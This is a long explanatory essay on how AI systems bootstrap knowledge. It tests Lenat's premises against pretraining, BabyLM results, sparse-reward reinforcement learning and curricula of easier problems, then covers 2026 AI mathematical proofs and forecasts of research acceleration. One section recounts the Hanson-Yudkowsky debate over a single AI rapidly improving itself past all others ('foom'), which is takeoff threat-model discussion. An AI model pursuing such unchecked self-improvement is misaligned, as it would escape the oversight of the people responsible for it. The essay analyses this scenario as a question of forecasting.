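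Faster computers help much less when an agent is very unlikely to reach its first success by chance. In Minecraft with the ordinary controls, an agent a million times faster than VPT's random agent would still need thousands of years to collect its first piece of wood by acting at random. People have to make that first success more likely by showing the agent what humans do, simplifying the controls or rewarding smaller steps. A less obvious difficulty in StarCraft is that an agent can win regularly and still never discover a better strategy that loses many games at first.

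Lenat's fourth premise, that the first large stock of knowledge must come from outside the system's own learning, is therefore false for Go and similar games, including Traveller, the war game Eurisko won. But there is no simulator or score for most of what Lenat wanted Cyc to know. A program can't play against itself to learn that people love their children, so it has to learn this from people or from what they have written.

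## How language models get started, and where they learn next

Language models get their first knowledge from text written by people. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a network tries to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a machine would need a good deal of common sense before it could learn from text. Pretraining avoids this requirement because a network can learn something from a passage without understanding it.

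Suppose the network chooses among 50,000 tokens. Before training, it gives each one a probability of roughly 1 in 50,000, so its guess about what follows "The dog chased the" is almost certain to be wrong. But the text contains the correct token. If that token is "cat", training raises the network's score for "cat" and slightly lowers its scores for all the others. If the only feedback were that the guess was wrong, the network would still have 49,999 candidates for this one word, and would be as badly off as the beginner with the circuit parts.

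The usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, so the push is strongest when the network is most wrong and fades as the prediction improves. By contrast, a learner that depends on rare successes gets the least feedback when it knows the least. The error also falls with partial progress. If the next word is "cat" and the network raises its probability from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500, the error on that word falls from 15.6 bits to 9.0, even though the network would still guess wrong nearly every time.

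The simplest model in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reads 8,192 tokens before each adjustment, so even its first adjustment combines about 8,000 of these corrections. The easiest thing to learn from them is how common each token is. If "the" makes up a twentieth of the text, learning this cuts the error on "the" from 15.6 bits to 4.3 and requires no knowledge of grammar. The network can then learn which words tend to follow which, and later what kinds of sentence follow each other. Text resembles the staircase functions of Abbe and colleagues because learning its simple patterns reduces the error before the network has found any complicated ones.

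So Lenat's second premise, that a learner with little knowledge gains little from each attempt, is false for pretraining. The fourth premise is closer to the truth, because the model's first large stock of knowledge does come from outside, as text. But people wrote that text for each other, so nobody had to encode it for a machine as Cyc's staff did.

### The order in which abilities appear

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words. In 2025 the organisers asked each team for copies of its model saved at intervals during training, from 1 million words to 1 billion, counting repeated text, and tested these copies on several abilities.

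Grammar improved steadily from early on. The test for it, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Another test compares models' and people's preferences for the past tense of invented verbs, such as "ved", "veeded" or "vode" for "veed". Scores on this test did not change for the first 10 to 50 million words, then began to rise. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the models may have moved from memorising past tenses to generalising about them.

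Other abilities followed no simple pattern. One test describes objects being put into and taken out of numbered boxes, and the model has to identify what each box contains at the end. Many models started with high scores, got worse, and then improved again. The early high scores probably came from a shortcut that happens to suit the test. The amount of training was not strongly related to how well the words a model rated as unlikely matched the words people read slowly.

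Large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in their instructions, with no further training. The BabyLM organisers tried testing their models this way and found that models of this scale couldn't do it reliably. They cite earlier research which found that the internal mechanism for it forms only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the size of the BabyLM corpus. This is a good example of Lenat's point that knowledge makes learning faster, since the model acquires a much quicker way of learning only after a lot of slow learning.

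The order doesn't prove that the early abilities are prerequisites for the later ones. McMurray's simulated word-learner also learned easy words before hard ones, though no word in that simulation depended on any other. A better test is to change the order of the training texts. If a language model has a narrow fringe during pretraining, it should learn faster from texts arranged from easy to hard.

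Many BabyLM teams have tried ordering the training texts, with disappointing results. It was the most popular approach in 2025, but changes to the network's design or to what it had to predict gave the best results. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, report that ordering texts by sentence length, range of vocabulary or grammatical complexity has not consistently helped. Methods that adapt to the model's current predictions have had more effect. One winning entry in 2025 hid words for the model to fill in, and concentrated on those it still predicted poorly.

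Putting training text in a planned order may add little because ordinary text already mixes easy and hard predictions. A physics textbook is full of words like "the" and "of", so a network that can't follow the physics can still learn from every page. Order may matter more when each stage of training replaces the one before. In *CurLL*, Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues (2025) used a language model to map the prerequisites among more than 1,300 school skills, then generated 23.4 billion tokens of text for five stages of childhood. When they trained a small model on the stages one after another, they found a trade-off between keeping earlier skills and transferring them to later ones.

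### How much text a model needs

Starting this way takes an enormous amount of text. Current models typically train on trillions of words, according to Bazin and colleagues. The BabyLM limit of 100 million words is meant to match how much language a person hears while growing up. A child who hears 20,000 words a day would reach that limit in just under 14 years, but would need about 137,000 years to hear a trillion words.

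How much of this text a model needs depends on what it has to learn. Some of the 2025 entries trained on 100 million words did about as well on the BLiMP grammar test as a version of Llama, Meta's language model, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On GLUE, which tests understanding with questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, they did worse than both Llama and people. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, they scored only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A hundred million words seem to be enough for much of English grammar but far too few for common sense. Such knowledge rarely appears in print, so a model may have to read a great deal to pick it up.

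Progress on the 100-million-word task has also slowed. The organisers retrained the previous year's winning system as a baseline, and no new entry in the main track beat it overall. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round with the same limits and a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

The comparison with children favours the models in some ways. A BabyLM entry may read its corpus about ten times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. Only 58 per cent of the corpus is speech or dialogue, and it includes simple encyclopedia articles that no toddler would hear. The grammar test is also fairly lenient, because it shows the model a correct version beside each ungrammatical sentence, and people can spot the error without one. Bazin and colleagues find that, even with these advantages, models trained on child-sized corpora generally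 do worse than people on tests of syntax. They add that making the corpora more realistic has had mixed effects, which suggests that children and language models learn in importantly different ways.

But a child also has help that a text-only model lacks. Parents point at things and look at what the child is looking at, and evolution has prepared the child's brain for the task. BabyLM has tried to supply some of this help, so far without much success. The track that combines text with pictures had a single entry in 2025, which did worse than the baselines. In another track, models could get feedback from a larger teacher model, but they generally did worse than models trained without feedback.

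Lenat was therefore right that a machine that starts out knowing very little learns slowly, if we measure by the number of words it needs. This did not make training impractical, because the text already existed and computers can read it very quickly.

### When every attempt fails

The bootstrapping problem comes back in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Developers often use tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The model writes a solution and gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. This reward is sparse and doesn't indicate which steps were good.

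In one common method, the model makes a group of G attempts at the same problem and compares them. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G) / G

Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and one succeeds. The average reward is 1/8, so the success scores +7/8 and each failure scores −1/8. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every attempt matches the average, so every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

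If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains at least one success and one failure with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. The table gives this probability for G = 8.

| Success rate on the problem | Groups that teach something |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 7.7 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 57 per cent |
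| 99 per cent | 7.7 per cent |

At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the model needs about 125 groups, or 1,000 attempts, to get one group it can learn from. Larger groups don't solve this. With 128 attempts in a group, about 12 per cent of groups are usable, but each group takes 16 times as many attempts, so the number of usable groups per attempt stays about the same.

The bottom rows present a different difficulty, because a problem stops being useful once the model can solve it reliably. *Frontier Learning* (2026) points out that a fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, and proposes using programs that keep generating new, suitably hard ones. The most useful problems are those the model fails often but not always.

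Choosing the right difficulty matters less when training supplies the answers. *Learning What Matters* (Chandhok, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions about images, and kept picking examples of the skills that were improving fastest. With a fifth of the labelled examples chosen this way, one model reached 98.8 per cent of the performance it got from the full set, compared with 95 per cent for a fifth chosen at random. A model that sees the right answer can learn something from almost any example, even a badly chosen one that might teach nothing to a model that depends on rewards.

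### Cleverer methods and easier examples

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested what helps when a model never succeeds. They used a star-shaped network, in which several branches lead out from a central point. The model sees a jumbled list of connections and has to give the route from the centre to the end of a particular branch. The task needs no outside knowledge, and the researchers could set its difficulty by changing the number and length of the branches.

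The hard version had ten branches of ten points each. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Ordinary group-based training failed, as expected, because every attempt scored zero. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried three methods designed to help models learn more from rare successes.

The first of these, VinePPO, is designed to reward individual steps. It has the model finish the solution several times from just before a step and several times from just after it, and credits the step with any increase in the success rate. But here the success rate was zero before and after every step, so no step got any credit.

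Another method uses a second model to judge whether each step makes success more likely. Prakash and Buvanesh tested judges that could solve the hard task about 65 and 85 per cent of the time. At least half of the steps received some credit, but the model being trained often ended up repeating the same characters or words. The researchers suspect that steps useful to the judge didn't help such a different model. The last method rewards a model for getting at least one success in several tries, which should encourage variety. It put so much weight on failures that training became unstable, and stabilising it produced no successes.

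All four methods worked on a small version with three branches of three points, where the model succeeded about 20 per cent of the time from the start. They could build on occasional successes, but none could produce the first one.

Adding easier examples worked. The researchers went back to ordinary training and used networks with five branches of five points for half of the problems. The model learned these first and then the hard ones. Much of the skill carried over directly. The judge that solved about 65 per cent of the hard problems had trained only on the five-branch networks.

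Some easy examples were useless. When the easier half of the examples had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer, which fails when there are ten. When the branches had only two points each, it learned to look up a single connection and never learned to go back and try another branch. In both cases it mastered the easy half and made no progress on the hard half. A mixture of all four kinds of network worked, so the researchers recommend including every available level of difficulty instead of trying to guess the right one.

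Prakash and Buvanesh think the easier problems teach reusable skills, such as following a branch to its end and then returning. The model can then search among sequences of skills instead of sequences of single tokens. Dechter and colleagues' E.C. algorithm shortened its searches in much the same way, and also failed without the easy tasks.

The experiment used one small model and one artificial task, so it doesn't show that clever methods always fail. The researchers also deliberately left out the usual remedy of training the model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. The Minecraft agent VPT started similarly, by imitating human players.

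### Problems that models write for themselves

Easier versions of a path-finding task are simple to generate, but a hard mathematics problem doesn't come with easier versions. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, asked whether a model could write easier problems for itself. They collected competition problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, had failed in all 128 attempts at each, and used half for training and half for testing.

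Their system, SOAR, uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student.

1. The teacher writes sets of 64 practice problems, with answers.
2. The student trains briefly on each set.
3. The student then attempts a sample of the hard training problems.
4. The teacher gets a reward for any improvement in the student's score.

The teacher never sees the hard problems. It learns which problems to write only from whether the student gets better at the hard ones. When the average improvement is large enough, the improved student becomes the new starting point, so the teacher has to find problems that help that student improve further.

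Sundaram and colleagues report their results as pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has about a 27 per cent chance of solving it within 32 attempts and a 72 per cent chance within 128. Training directly on the hard problems from one collection gave a pass@32 of 9.6 per cent on the test half. Training that also used the teacher's problems raised this by 9.3 points, nearly doubling it. Direct training with four times as many attempts per problem added only 2.8 points.

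The starting success rate wasn't quite zero, though. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it will fail 128 attempts in a row more than half the time. SOAR therefore shows that a model can improve from an extremely low success rate, which is a little easier than improving in the situation Prakash and Buvanesh created.

Another language model judged that only about a third of the practice problems had fully correct answers and that 63 per cent made mathematical sense. The problems still produced about three-quarters of the benefit of adding 6,750 real problems from the same collection. The teacher also got no better at solving the hard problems itself, so the ability to write useful exercises seems partly separate from the ability to solve the problems they prepare a learner for.

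Sundaram and colleagues compared this teacher with one rewarded for writing moderately difficult problems, whether or not they helped with the hard ones. The second teacher's answers were correct more often, at 55 per cent, but its problems covered a much narrower range of ideas. Students learned less from them on average, and one of the three teachers trained this way produced almost no progress. A moderate success rate shows that a learner can sometimes solve a problem, but not that solving it will help the learner progress. The two-branch networks had the same defect, and so did many of the jobs on AM's agenda.

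Later work gives the model more detailed feedback. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts with 29,434 mathematics problems and no answers. A model can supply its own answers by solving each problem several times and taking the most common result, but this works badly on the problems it most needs to learn. One version of Qwen3, a later Alibaba model, was unsure about 9,218 of the problems. On 28 per cent of those, no answer appeared in at least half of its eight attempts, and on the rest the most common answer was wrong almost a third of the time.

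Chen and colleagues therefore had the model write easier related problems, and kept those on which at least six of its eight attempts agreed. They then gave a fixed copy of the model the original problem and the worked solutions to the easier ones. The model being trained wrote its own solution to the original problem, without the easier problems in its input. At each step the copy gave a probability for each possible next token, and training moved the model's probabilities towards the copy's. The model got graded feedback on every token, much as in pretraining, and no longer depended on a reward for the final answer.

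With the models' long private reasoning turned off, average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 41 to 54 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 44 to 66 per cent for one with 8 billion. Published results for the same kind of training with correct solutions showed gains of 5 and 8 points. Those runs cut off solutions much earlier, which may explain part of the difference. But the easier problems also worked better when Chen and colleagues used the same settings for both. With the private reasoning turned on, the gains were about 3 points.

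Easier problems can help a model even without training. In *Asking the Right Questions* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes an easier problem, solves it, and then attempts the original with that solution included in its input. This raised the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 69.8 to 72.8 per cent on a set of hard competition problems. Having the model revise its own solutions did slightly better, at 73.2 per cent. The best of the easier problems raised success by 13 per cent on average, but others made the model do worse. The researchers had to identify the best ones by testing how well models solved the original problem after seeing each, so a model couldn't choose them this way for an unsolved problem. The researchers also found that training on examples of good questions helps a model write better ones.

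### Whether the training creates new abilities

In most of these experiments, the model had already learned a good deal of mathematics. Researchers therefore disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable.

Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) take the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They found that models did better after reinforcement learning than before it when given one attempt per problem, but this advantage shrank as the number of attempts rose to about 128. If the original model can solve nearly the same problems given enough attempts, the training has mostly made its good solutions more frequent.

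For example, suppose a model solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5.5 to 45 per cent, but its pass@128 has fallen from about 86 to 50 per cent, because it can no longer solve the second problem.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) gives evidence for the other view. In its experiment, a model has to apply one function to the result of another. If f reverses a word and g doubles it, for example, f(g("cat")) is "tactac". After reinforcement learning, models could work out combinations that they had not seen in training and that the original model could not handle. They learned new skills by combining old ones, as Lenat's first premise describes.

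Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, argue that both sides are right about different tasks. Nobody can say exactly what data a commercial model was trained on, so they trained small models, with 100 million parameters, entirely on artificial arithmetic puzzles. In each puzzle, quantities such as the number of elephants in a zoo depend on one another, and the difficulty is the number of operations needed to reach the answer. They counted an attempt as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

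Pretraining covered puzzles with 2 to 10 operations. The model could then solve some puzzles with 11 to 14 operations if it had 128 attempts, but almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to copies of this model, training each on puzzles from a different range of difficulty.

On puzzles with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved success on the first attempt but never raised pass@128, whatever difficulty the models had trained on. This agrees with what Yang Yue's group found. But models that trained on puzzles with 11 to 14 operations, at the edge of their competence, got better at those and at puzzles with 15 to 20 operations, which they had not trained on. Pass@128 rose by as much as 42 points. Training on much easier or much harder puzzles did not produce the same gains.

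Zhang and colleagues also tested how much pretraining the later stage needs. They set some puzzles in a second context, such as a school instead of a zoo, and included only the simplest of these, with 2 operations, in pretraining. The reinforcement learning then used both contexts at every level up to 20 operations. The models failed to transfer their skills to the second context when it made up none or only 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, but they succeeded at 1 per cent, even on the hardest puzzles. Pretraining used 10 billion tokens, so 1 per cent amounts to about 100 million tokens of very simple examples.

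On the hardest puzzles, models did 10.8 per cent better when part of the computing budget went to extra predictive training on puzzles at the edge of their competence before reinforcement learning began. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers raised first-attempt scores by another 4 to 5 points. The models were tiny, and every long puzzle was made of the same simple operations, so the results may not carry over to subjects where the next step needs an idea that no combination of familiar steps suggests.

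The dispute matters less for the bootstrapping argument than it first appears, because making an existing skill more reliable can bring a new one within reach. Suppose a hard task needs two skills, and the model succeeds at each once in 1,000 attempts. If the two are independent, it completes the task about once in a million attempts and learns nothing from almost every group of eight attempts. If practice on easier tasks raises each skill to 50 per cent, the model completes the hard task a quarter of the time and can learn from about 90 per cent of groups. The practice only made existing skills more reliable, but it moved the task from far beyond the model's fringe to inside it.

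## What the argument implies for human-level capability

In a 1987 graph, Lenat and Feigenbaum forecast how a machine would reach and then exceed human-level capability. They expected progress to be slow until the system knew roughly what people commonly know, and then fast while it learned from text and teachers. At the frontier of human knowledge, it could learn more only through discovery, and they didn't predict how fast that would be.

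Language models did learn quickly from text, but not in the order forecast. They started reading without any common sense and acquired it from what they read. They have also reached the frontier in mathematics. Litt (2026) recalls in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI systems couldn't reliably add two numbers three years earlier. By September 2026 they were resolving major open questions on their own, with no obvious pause at the frontier. We can't tell from these dates how much of the speed came from knowledge, because developers were also adding computing power and improving their methods.

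### The exchange over Eurisko

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in blog posts about how suddenly such a climb might happen. The posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected a single AI to eventually improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind within weeks or even hours, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson expected improvement to be spread across many projects.

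Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, and that Lenat had wasted his time on Cyc afterwards. In his view, Eurisko lacked insight, meaning knowledge that makes a wide range of problems take much less work to solve. Calculus is an example, because it lets a physicist find answers almost directly that would otherwise take a long search.

Hanson replied on the blog Overcoming Bias that anyone who rated Eurisko so highly should consider the lesson Lenat took from it, which Hanson summed up as "architecture is overrated". Architecture here means a program's design, as opposed to what it knows. If Lenat was right, a sudden takeoff by one clever design is less likely, because the new program would start out knowing very little, and older programs that knew more would stay ahead while it caught up.

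Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and the tools don't seem to have made the team unusually productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that a tool usually needs a few big insights as well as thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

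Yudkowsky doubted that Cyc had any real content. One test was to replace all the English names in a program with random strings and see what it could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play as well as before. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but only the names connected the rest of its entries to anything in the world. Hanson answered that people would fail this test too, because nobody could hold a conversation if someone replaced every word they spoke or heard.

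Language models make the test harder to interpret. Their training treats tokens as arbitrary numbers, so a model should learn about as well from text in which every word had been consistently replaced with a random string, though people would need the key to talk to it. Arbitrary symbols therefore don't prevent a system from learning useful knowledge if it is trained on enough sentences showing how people use them, which Cyc was not.

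Yudkowsky expected a sudden takeoff mainly because of feedback. An AI that improves the algorithm it uses to store memories may also get better at finding the next improvement. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, where the outcome depends on tiny differences in how many new neutrons each neutron produces. After 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.9994 leaves only a quarter of one per cent of the original number, while 1.0006 leaves about 400 times the original number. Lenat and Feigenbaum's campfire was a similar image, but they thought the missing fuel was common knowledge, while Yudkowsky cared more about the quality of the algorithms.

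The two sides were closer than they sound, since an insight is a piece of knowledge. They disagreed mainly about whether a mind needs only a few insights or an enormous number of details.

### How the predictions turned out

The table compares some of the claims they made between 2008 and 2013 with what happened.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising start? | Yes | No | Leading models learned without it |
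| What would matter most? | Content and computing power | A few deep insights about design | Huge amounts of text and computing power, with fairly simple designs |
| Would designs become more alike? | Yes, as in other technologies | Probably not before takeoff | Most leading models use one basic design, the transformer |
| How much hardware would a human-level mind need? | A great deal | Perhaps a desktop computer from 2008 | Large data centres for training |

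Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc. Hanson had expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge, and thought machines that could use Cyc would arrive well before machines that could use ordinary human writing. The reverse happened. A network that learns by prediction benefits more from quantity and variety than from the tidy structure that seemed likely to make Cyc's knowledge easier for a machine to use, and there is far more text than there is content in Cyc. By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format for Cyc.

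Hanson did better than Yudkowsky on the broader question of what makes AI capable. People who believed Yudkowsky in 2008 would have been very surprised by how much of the next decade's progress depended on more computation. Yudkowsky has since said that this reflects the limitations of researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science. He could be right, because children learn language from far less text than models do, so more efficient ways of learning must exist. But nobody has yet found a way to train a leading model on a desktop computer.

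Hanson was also right that content matters a great deal, although Lenat's conclusion that people had to enter it by hand did not follow. Yudkowsky had argued that a system must be able to generate knowledge and can't simply be given it as a list of statements. Language models support both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views, because they need an enormous amount of human content but extract it with a general learning method.

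Hanson's emphasis on content counts against a sudden takeoff only if content takes a long time to acquire. Yudkowsky had described a resource overhang, a large store that a system could take all at once after it gained access. Human writing turned out to be such a store. People took centuries to produce it, but a model can train on much of it in months, which weakens Hanson's case. However, the same text was available to every large developer, so several made rapid progress at about the same time. Progress has been faster than Hanson's admiration for Cyc would suggest, and more widely shared than Yudkowsky expected. Neither fact rules out a more sudden change once AI does most of the research.

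### New proofs and old ideas

A system that has read everything people have written can still make discoveries by combining what it has read. Someone who knows three branches of mathematics well can pair them in three ways, while a system that knows sixty can pair them in 1,770. These combinations are the long fringe Lenat had in mind, and the first important AI result of 2026 seems to fit that idea.

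In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. With five points, for example, the most is seven of the ten pairs. Mathematicians believed that for large n no arrangement could do much better than certain grids, but the model found an infinite family of arrangements that do. According to an Ars Technica article reposted on SoylentNews (2026), the model cleverly combined existing ideas from several subfields without introducing any new technique. Alberto, in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, cites mathematicians who found original and ingenious ideas in the work. Both descriptions could be correct, since people also get many of their new ideas by combining old ones.

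The Unique Games Conjecture is a better candidate for something new. It implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. One example is splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A known method always gets at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee more unless a large class of problems that seem hard are all easy.

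OpenAI released an AI proof on 6 October 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports the reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. Moshkovitz wrote that it felt like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics" and complained that it named earlier results without explaining why they applied. But she also found that it introduces a completely new construction. Because she knew the earlier attempts well, this is strong evidence that the model did more than combine published results. People were making progress too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

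The proof was one of 372 groups of results that OpenAI released that day. Zvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that a single model tried about 4,000 open problems, mostly with one simple prompt, and used an average of three hours of computing per solution. People had often spent much longer. Yuen (2026) writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that an earlier batch of OpenAI results covered a problem Yuen had spent a couple of years on in graduate school.

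A critic of the October release asked in *Slopocalypse* whether the model had got some proofs from mathematicians' private work. If it had, those proofs would already have been inside the frontier of human knowledge, though unpublished. The question is reasonable for particular results, but private work would be a poor explanation for the whole collection, because mathematicians would have to have kept solutions to hundreds of open problems unpublished.

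The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of a more general version, made with Claude. The hypothesis is that a certain function, closely connected with the distribution of the primes, has all its important zeros on a single line. The October release had already included a proof that a whole strip some way from the line contains none, a huge improvement on what people knew. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the length of the November proof at 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

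It is too early to say how new the ideas in that proof are. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł as saying that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it. According to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, others soon cut the proof to 300,000 lines and leading mathematicians were beginning to understand it. The proof's ideas could be new even if nobody understands them yet, but people can't build on them until they do.

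### Why mathematics came first

In mathematics, unlike in most subjects, a model can get a reliable reward for discovering something nobody knows. Lean can check a proof that no teacher could have supplied, much as a game of Go can be scored by its rules even if no person has played it before.

The October results also suggest that the model can sometimes solve problems at the frontier. If each of the 372 groups answered one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent of those it tried. A model with a 9 per cent chance of solving each problem could learn from about half of its groups of eight attempts. In reality, the model probably solves some problems nearly every time and many never, which would leave it far fewer groups to learn from. But each new theorem may help with the next, so the model could become able to solve some of the problems it now never solves.

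Inventing a good concept is harder to reward than proving a theorem. A definition's value depends on what people later do with it, which a proof checker can't measure. In the interview *AI and the future of math*, Patel and the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discuss how it can take a century to verify a conceptual breakthrough. AM had this problem on a small scale, since it produced concepts that were well defined but led to nothing useful.

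The Defector article raises a related worry. Mathematicians develop new conjectures while struggling with old ones, so solving the old ones very quickly could use up good questions faster than anyone replaces them. Each result would then remove an item from the fringe without adding another. This would be a serious limit if only people could ask good questions. It seems more likely to be temporary, because a system that can solve such problems may also learn to pose them, though it is harder to judge whether a question is good than whether a proof is correct.

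Outside mathematics, discovery usually has to wait for evidence from the world. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, describes an AI proof that quantum computers have no enormous advantage on a certain class of problems with random inputs. An employee of the start-up Physical Superintelligence found the proof with Anthropic's Fable 5.2, and deduction was enough to settle the question. In physics, by contrast, experiments have to confirm what the computer concludes, as the company's chief executive, Matt Pines, said in UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*.

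Suppose a research project takes 60 days of thinking and programming and 40 days of waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking and programming a hundred times faster, the project still takes 40.6 days, so it is only about two and a half times as fast. AI could shorten the wait by choosing more informative experiments, running more of them in parallel or replacing some with simulations, but the project can't finish faster than the remaining experiments allow.

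### Whether discovery will keep accelerating

Acceleration would matter most in AI research, because better AI could do more of the research that improves AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

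The share of work that Claude leads rose strikingly fast in six months, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, the same projects would finish about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude's share were 90 per cent, they would finish at most ten times as fast. The speed of research therefore depends much more on the last few tasks that still need people or long training runs than on the first few that Claude takes over.

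The strongest evidence for a slowdown comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared growth in several industries with the number of researchers behind it. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They calculated that research effort across the American economy has to double about every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

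For a rough estimate of what this would mean for AI, we can measure progress in years' worth at today's speed and assume that ideas become twice as hard to find with every 13 years' worth. If AI raises research effort tenfold and effort then stays level, the speed of progress is 10 ÷ 2^(p/13) times today's speed, where p is the progress made so far. Progress is ten times as fast at first, but it returns to today's speed after about 17 years because the remaining ideas are ten times as hard to find. By then the world has made about 43 years' worth of progress, compared with about 12 if effort had never increased.

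The result depends on research effort staying constant, and AI's probably won't. AI's discoveries can make it more capable, and companies can run more copies of it as computers improve. Discovery would keep accelerating if each advance increased AI's research capacity more than it increased the difficulty of the next advance. Yudkowsky's chain reaction has the same kind of threshold. Bloom and colleagues measured how much harder ideas became for people to find. People can't copy themselves or rewrite their own methods of thinking, so we can't tell from these figures which side of the threshold AI research is on.

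The third premise of Lenat's argument, that learning speeds up with knowledge, is therefore still unsettled past the frontier of what humans know. Progress in mathematics appears to be accelerating rapidly in 2026, but part of this may come from connections that were already implicit in the literature. If so, progress should slow once models have worked through them. The Unique Games proof is some evidence against this explanation, since its central construction does not seem to have been implicit in the literature.

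### Learning from experience instead of text

David Silver and Richard Sutton think human text is a poor foundation for going beyond human-level capability. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that future agents will learn mainly by acting and observing the results. They predict that data from this experience will eventually far exceed the human data used to train today's systems, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. They expect agents to keep learning for months or years, helped by world models like DreamerV3's.

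Part of their case is that there is no text to learn from beyond the frontier of human knowledge. A model that imitates people can inherit their mistakes, and only contact with the world will correct a mistake that everybody makes. Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that learn continually. They argue in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Sutton estimates that language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence.

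Silver left DeepMind to pursue the idea at a London company, Ineffable Intelligence. The company aims to build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. By September it had added six people with the title of cofounder, according to Kahn's (2026) *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.

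Three of the six had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, an awkward precedent for the company because it relied so heavily on human games. AlphaGo Zero is the better precedent, but it had exact rules and an evenly matched opponent, and an agent that starts from nothing in a chemistry laboratory has neither.

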